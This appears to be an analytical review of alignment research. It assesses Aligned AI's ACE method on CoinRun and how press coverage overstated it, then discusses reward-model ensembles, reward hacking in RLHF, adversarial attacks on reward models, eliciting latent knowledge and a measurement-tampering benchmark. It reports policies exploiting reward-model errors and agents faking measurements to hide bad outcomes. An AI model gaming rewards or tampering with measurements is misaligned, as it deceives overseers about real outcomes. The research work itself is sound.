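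"Solving" is still too strong a word, because the retrained agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It's unclear from the paper why. Some failures may come from a candidate reward that detects the coin imperfectly, and others from lack of skill, since an agent that trained for 200 million steps on coins at the right end had little reason to learn to turn around. An agent trained on random coin positions with the true reward would have shown how high a score is possible, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't report one.

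Unlike the standard agent, the retrained agent also explored 50 levels of the new kind and then trained on them for 100,000 steps. That is only 0.05% of the standard agent's training, so general practice probably explains little of the gain. Practice on levels where the agent has to change direction could matter more. Giving the standard agent the same extra training with the "right end" candidate as its reward would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the reward.

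Needing access to the new setting is a serious restriction outside a game. The 50 levels used as target data came from the same distribution as the test, and the coin's random position thoroughly broke the correlation. An agent in a new factory or on a new road would have to gather such data while its goal was still ambiguous. A designer who knew that the coin's position would vary could also have varied it during training.

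The agent's best score depended on a human judging which candidate was right. The abstract states that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment, which is true of the rewards the game gives out but not of this judgment. Armstrong and colleagues describe the judgment as a single bit of information, and it takes far less work than labeling thousands of frames. They don't report testing how reliably people choose, but mistakes are unlikely in CoinRun because one image shows a coin and the other doesn't. They write in a footnote that the agent would eventually be able to make this selection itself, and leave that to later papers.

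The paper covers one environment and one pair of goals. It describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't give the loss function, the network that computed the candidate rewards or the settings. Its conclusion is more modest than its subtitle in calling success in one test environment "a good start", but it then says, without evidence from the experiment, that ACE should solve many other test problems and could scale to a full solution.

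### The announcement and Fortune's report

Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, makes stronger claims than the paper. It presents the company as the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark, by teaching an AI to "think" in human-like concepts. The release gives no scores, and the paper defines no threshold for surpassing the benchmark. In the release, Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and predicted self-driving cars that could travel from San Francisco to Phoenix on unfamiliar streets.

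The release also omits the human choice, stating that ACE notices the changes in the test levels and works out that it should go for the coin, as a human would. It lists the inability to identify the correct goal without human intervention as a weakness of other AI systems, but the company's own agent scored 65.42% without that intervention.

In a Fortune magazine article on the company's claim, Kahn (2023) gave the main scores correctly as 59% and 72%, and added that the result had yet to hold up in real-world testing. Three details differ from the paper:

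- Kahn attributes the 59% to the previous best AI software. It is the score of the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained themselves. They note that it isn't comparable with the figures of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.
- Kahn compares that agent with one performing random actions. The baseline always moved right, and an agent that went left as often as right would probably have done much worse.
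- Kahn describes ACE as forming two hypotheses and then testing which one better accounts for the new data. The new levels contained no rewards, so they couldn't favor either hypothesis. In the paper, a person decides.

The last difference matters most, because it turns a method that narrows down a question for a person into one that finds the answer without them. Kahn also reports that the agent needed 50 examples to learn the correct objective, but doesn't mention the 100,000 further training steps. Armstrong told Kahn that half as many examples already gave good progress, and that the aim was to need none, so that a system would find the right goal the first time it met something new. Kahn's example was an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018, where a system that had to explore 50 new situations first would not have helped.

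At the time, the company had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and was waiting for a patent on ACE. It planned to sell alignment tools to all developers, because it thought the largest laboratories would adopt alignment research anyway and others might not. In 2022 it had released an open-source program to block attempts to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules. In September 2023 it won a prize for software that measures and reduces gender bias in language models.

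### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside Aligned AI could not examine ACE's loss until Daniels and colleagues published it in 2025. Armstrong had told Filan years earlier that the company was getting around to writing up the method. Four of the CoinRun paper's five authors co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Aligned AI paid for part of the work.

The 2025 paper gives the loss, datasets, learning rates and weight of the disagreement term for each task, so an outside group can test ACE as a method for training classifiers. Some of the code, for an experiment with language models, was to be released only after the paper was accepted. The datasets did not include HappyFaces, so the 2022 scores remain unconfirmed, though anyone could now run the published loss on that benchmark.

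The paper covers only classifiers with two labels and contains no agent, learned reward or CoinRun experiment. It doesn't establish whether the 2023 algorithm used the same loss, and it doesn't provide the automatic selection promised in the CoinRun paper.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the CoinRun result, and the company doesn't appear to have published a second experiment with an agent. The company's most substantial research publication since then is the 2025 paper, which addresses a narrower problem that others can test.

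An outside group could try to replicate the result by training a two-headed classifier on rewarded and unrewarded frames and applying the published loss to frames from the new levels. One difficulty is that the two candidates would rarely disagree, because in most frames the agent is at neither the coin nor the right end and both predict no reward. If they disagreed on two of the 50 saved steps in each level, the mix rate would be 4%. Even the lower of the two bounds that Daniels and colleagues tested, 10%, would then force the heads to disagree about frames in which nothing relevant happens. The group would have to set a bound below 10% or select frames before training.

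A learned reward also has to meet a stricter standard than a classifier, because an agent trained on it can seek out the situations where it is wrong. Even if the reward function is wrong in only 1% of situations, those may be the ones where reward is easiest to earn.

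## Applying the method to reward models and language models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and further training pushes the language model (the policy) toward high-scoring answers. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons about equally well, just as two rewards fit the CoinRun levels. Researchers have built many ensembles of reward models in response, but nobody appears to have published a system that trains reward models to disagree and then selects one.

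### Equal accuracy, different scores

In an early study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

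The models differed much more on new outputs. When each picked the best of 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Training a policy against one reward model further reduced the agreement between the models' rankings, which was lowest between models from different pretraining runs.

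Averaging several reward models helped, and it helped more when the models had different pretraining seeds than when they had different fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often the highest-scoring of several sampled summaries beat a summary from the same policy without this selection.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
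| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons decided the winners, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons also rated the ensembles above single models.

The ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores through errors in the reward model. About half of the answers from a policy trained against a helpfulness ensemble were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Policies trained against individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways.

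These comparisons differ from the cow photographs because length is far from perfectly correlated with preference. People often preferred the shorter summary. But the data contain few summaries as long as those the policy eventually produced, so they provide little evidence about where extra length stops being useful.

More recent work has found that the choice of pretrained model systematically affects a reward model's scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

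In experiments with identical data and settings, the gap between reward models built on Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but persisted with 77,000 comparisons. Training on about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Mixing base models is therefore an easy way to get variety, though it doesn't ensure that any member of the ensemble has learned the intended rule.

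### Averaging, warning and selecting

Suppose three reward models score an answer 2, 2 and −4. A developer can combine the scores cautiously, so that the policy gains less from an answer that only some members score highly. The options include the average, which is 0, the average minus one standard deviation, which is −2.8, and the minimum, which is −4. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average was usually the best or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

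A developer can also treat the spread as a warning and ask a person about the answer, or decide which member follows the intended rule and drop the others. Only this last use, selection, is the two-stage method. If the third model follows the intended rule, selection keeps its score of −4 here and its scores everywhere else, even where both other models disagree with it.

Averaging the members' scores and treating their disagreement as a warning both fail when the members share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. If every judge model gives an answer a 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 3 with every judge overrating it by 4. The scores and their spread are the same in both cases.

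A standard formula shows how little averaging helps against correlated errors. If J judges each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and no number of judges reduces it below 0.5σ². In Afrin and Shihab's test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly shows that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that the biased average reward would produce.

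Selection uses outside evidence, because a person labels the disputed answers, but the selected member doesn't outperform the average in every ensemble. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The judges' average chose a correct answer for 12 problems, and the judge that had done best on separate data did so for nine. This difference could be due to chance, but the single judge clearly overstated the quality of its picks more than the average did. The judges had not been trained to disagree, so there was little reason to expect one of them to have a useful rule that the others lacked.

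### Running the two stages on preference data

Suppose people pick the more accurate of two answers, and in every labeled comparison the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Accuracy is then the intended feature, and length is the spurious one. The target data must include pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate.

The best source of such pairs is probably a policy that has already trained against an ordinary reward model. Its answers exaggerate whatever that reward model scores too highly, as with the lists and long summaries. A developer can pair these answers with ones from before that training. Pairs made only from the earlier answers take less work to produce, but they resemble the labeled data more, so their spurious ratio is likely to be high.

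Disagreement should concern choices between answers, not raw scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

where r is the score. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities. If one model scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, their scores are 10 apart but their predictions are the same. A loss that rewarded distance between scores would encourage such offsets, the simplest form of learner collusion. With p as each candidate's prediction, a pair of answers becomes an input with two possible labels, and DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can all use it.

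If the program shows the two answers in each pair in random order, every candidate picks the first one half the time, so DivDis's label-frequency prior should be 50%. When two candidates disagree, either is also equally likely to be the one that picks the first answer, which suits the standard version of ACE.

The symmetry also excludes the mixed rules of the cow example. Consider a rule that picks the first answer only if it is both longer and more accurate. When one answer is longer and the other is more accurate, this rule picks whichever comes second, so swapping the answers changes its choice. A reward model that gives each answer a fixed score can't behave this way. If choices depend only on which answer is longer and which is more accurate, the only rules left are "longer" and "more accurate". Real reward models can still blend the two by weighing how much longer or more accurate an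 answer is.

Noise in human preferences makes it harder to tell whether a candidate fits the source data. Ordinary reward models get only about 70% of held-out comparisons right on tasks with noisy preferences, so it is reasonable to require each candidate to match that accuracy. A candidate that is several points worse probably disagrees with the others because it ignores some of the labels.

A program can find comparisons for people to label by sampling 16 answers to a prompt and selecting the one that each candidate reward model scores highest. If two models have different top answers, they rank those two answers in opposite orders, so a person's choice between the answers supports one model over the other.

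There is little evidence so far that labeling the comparisons on which ensemble members disagree works better than labeling random ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with their reweighted ensemble of 100 heads. After one label, random choice gave 85.3% accuracy and two active methods each gave 84.3%. After 40 labels, random choice gave 88.8%, and the active methods gave 89.0% and 89.8%. According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier work on language reward models also found that choosing by disagreement did no better than random choice. Those ensembles were not trained to disagree, so much of their disagreement may have been noise.

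*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) looks for conflict between one reward model and the policy. For each answer, the method measures how many standard deviations the reward lies above or below the average for that prompt, does the same for the answer's log-probability under the policy, and takes the difference. An answer with a reward two deviations above average and a log-probability one below gets a conflict score of 3. People then judge the answers with the highest scores. The method improved alignment on two tasks, even with a biased reward model.

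Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume a strong policy. This is dangerous with the list-format answers, because the conflict score can be close to zero if a policy often writes lists and the reward model overrates them.

### Systems that come close

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains reward models to differ in their weights. Each member n adds a small correction BₙAₙ, the product of two thin matrices, to the frozen weights of a shared language model. A term in the loss encourages the rows across all the A matrices to be independent. During policy training, the method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from the reward. Zhai and colleagues report that this penalty reduced reward hacking in summarization and question answering.

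For two reasons, the design is unsuitable for selecting a single member. The preference loss applies to the members' average score, so no individual member has to fit the comparisons. Members with different weights can also give the same answers. At the start of training, for example, the random A matrices are already nearly independent, but every B matrix is zero, so all the corrections are zero.

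Lee and colleagues' reweighting method comes closer to the disambiguate stage. To make the heads differ, it adds the output of a fixed random network to each one. It has no loss term for disagreement, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may still collapse into one function. The gains were modest on RewardBench, the benchmark of chatbot comparisons described earlier. With ten labels for each of the benchmark's more than 20 kinds of task, or over 200 labels in total, the reweighted heads scored only 1.3 points above the single reward model they started from. With a larger starting model, the score rose from 94.0% to 95.0%.

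The results also suggest that picking a single head may be the wrong final step for preferences. With 20 labels, putting nearly all the weight on the heads with the fewest errors reached 92.9% on ten kinds of task, while the default, which spreads the weight more evenly, reached 93.7%. Human preferences may combine several features, so a mixture of heads can fit them better than any one head.

The heads seem to have covered only part of what people wanted. Reweighting them for harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on that kind of comparison scored 73.3%. Either the right rule was missing from the ensemble or a few labels were not enough to find it. Disagreement training could help if the rule was missing. A first test would take little compute, because the ten reward heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025)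 share a two-billion-parameter model and have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

### Outputs that nobody foresaw

Training shifts a policy's outputs toward whatever the chosen reward model favors, so target data collected before training soon go out of date. A candidate reward model that ranked every pair in the old data correctly may misjudge the new answers. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they don't affect which photographs they receive.

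One response is to search for bad answers before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second language model, the adversary, to write answers that a reward model R₁ scores highly and another reward model R₂ scores low. The adversary maximizes

R₁ − λR₂, with λ usually above 1,

among answers that R₁ scores above the policy's average. Against three leading reward models, more than 80% of its attacks succeeded. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

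Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as rejected examples and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the new reward models for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

This method has no selection step. It assumes R₂ is right in every extreme disagreement, and no person checks this. In a simulation where a stronger reward model stood in for true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on the policy's ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the adversary's (−0.70). The assumption is therefore reasonable when the adversary's answers are gibberish. But if R₁ had learned to reward accuracy and R₂ to reward length, the adversary could find short, accurate answers, and the next round of training would count them as bad. A two-stage version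 could use the adversary to produce target pairs and have a person decide which model is right.

The adversary is also unlikely to find errors that R₁ and R₂ share. Disagreement training might expose some of them. For example, once the policy has started writing long lists, the disagreement term can push one candidate to score lists low, as long as that candidate still fits the labeled comparisons. This is the best reason to expect the two-stage method to do better than an ordinary ensemble, but the disagreement term can do this only after the lists have appeared, so a developer would have to repeat both stages throughout training.

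The number of labels would be manageable. A hundred rounds with 16 labels each would take 1,600 comparisons, about 2% of the 77,000 in one of the datasets that Christian and colleagues used. The developer also has to catch each new kind of answer before it does harm. That is realistic for a chatbot in training, where the developer can pause and inspect the outputs, but much less realistic for an agent already acting in the world.

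### Disputes that people cannot settle

Repeating the procedure doesn't help if people pick the wrong answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that many comparisons have no clear right answer, especially between similar outputs, and that satisfying the raters doesn't show that their judgments capture what matters.

Suppose one candidate scores true answers highly and another scores convincing answers highly. They disagree when a false answer is more convincing than a true one. Raters who can't check the facts will tend to favor the second candidate, and more labels from them won't help, as with the hard X-rays. Other models can't dependably replace the raters. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

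The AI system may contain the missing information. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed the problem of extracting this information and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault, where a thief might fool the cameras. A readout, a function that takes the system's internal activations as input, should output whether the diamond is still there. People can label the cases they can check, but two different readouts fit those labels. One reports what the system's internal state implies about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images.

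One could apply the two-stage method to this problem by training several candidate readouts and choosing among them. The center's objections to simpler training schemes also apply here. A readout that predicts human conclusions fits every label people give, including the mistaken ones, and it may be simpler than the intended readout if the system represents the world very differently from people. The diversify stage could then produce readouts that predict what various people would believe, some better informed than others, but not the intended readout. Ordinary labels can't settle the choice either, because a readout that predicts a person's conclusions differs from the intended one exactly where that person is mistaken.

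### ACE's test on tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a small, concrete problem of this kind, a measurement-tampering task. Each example describes an agent's behavior and includes several measurements of whether the outcome was good. In the trusted data, the measurements are always accurate. The untrusted data are harder, and the agent may tamper with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. About 10% of the untrusted examples are fake positives, in which the measurements look good but the outcome is bad.

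The two candidate concepts are "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive". They give the same labels on the trusted data, which serve as labeled source data, but different labels on some of the untrusted data, which ACE uses without labels. The agent tampers only when the outcome is bad, so the intended head can be identified without a person having to choose between the heads.

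The test used two existing datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with language models of 350 million and one billion parameters. The score is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones. Besides DivDis, ACE had three competitors:

- A classifier trained only on the trusted data.
- A model trained on all the measurements, which predicts whether every measurement will be positive.
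- A tamper probe, trained to tell untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples.

The tamper probe did best, with an AUC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE was clearly better than the first two competitors but worse than the probe. DivDis also beat those two on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. All scores are averages over eight random seeds.

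The probe relies on failed tampering, because the measurements contradict each other only when the agent fakes some and misses others. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave such contradictions. This is the strongest argument for using ACE here, but they did not test it on data without failed attempts.

Small differences between the scores deserve little weight. The benchmark's creators reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe, and Daniels and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the random seed and data order used to train the underlying model. The setting also favored ACE, whose assumed lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate was close to the true share of fake positives.

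Daniels and colleagues also caution that, because all the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, the heads may learn to disagree about difficult examples in general, including those with a good outcome.

The test also avoided both difficulties that reward models face. The untrusted data were fixed, and no agent trained against ACE's detector, so nothing pushed the tampering toward forms that the detector would miss. And because the tampering only made bad outcomes look good, the disputed cases could be resolved without human judgment. If an agent sometimes made good outcomes look bad, someone would again have to find out what had really happened in those cases.
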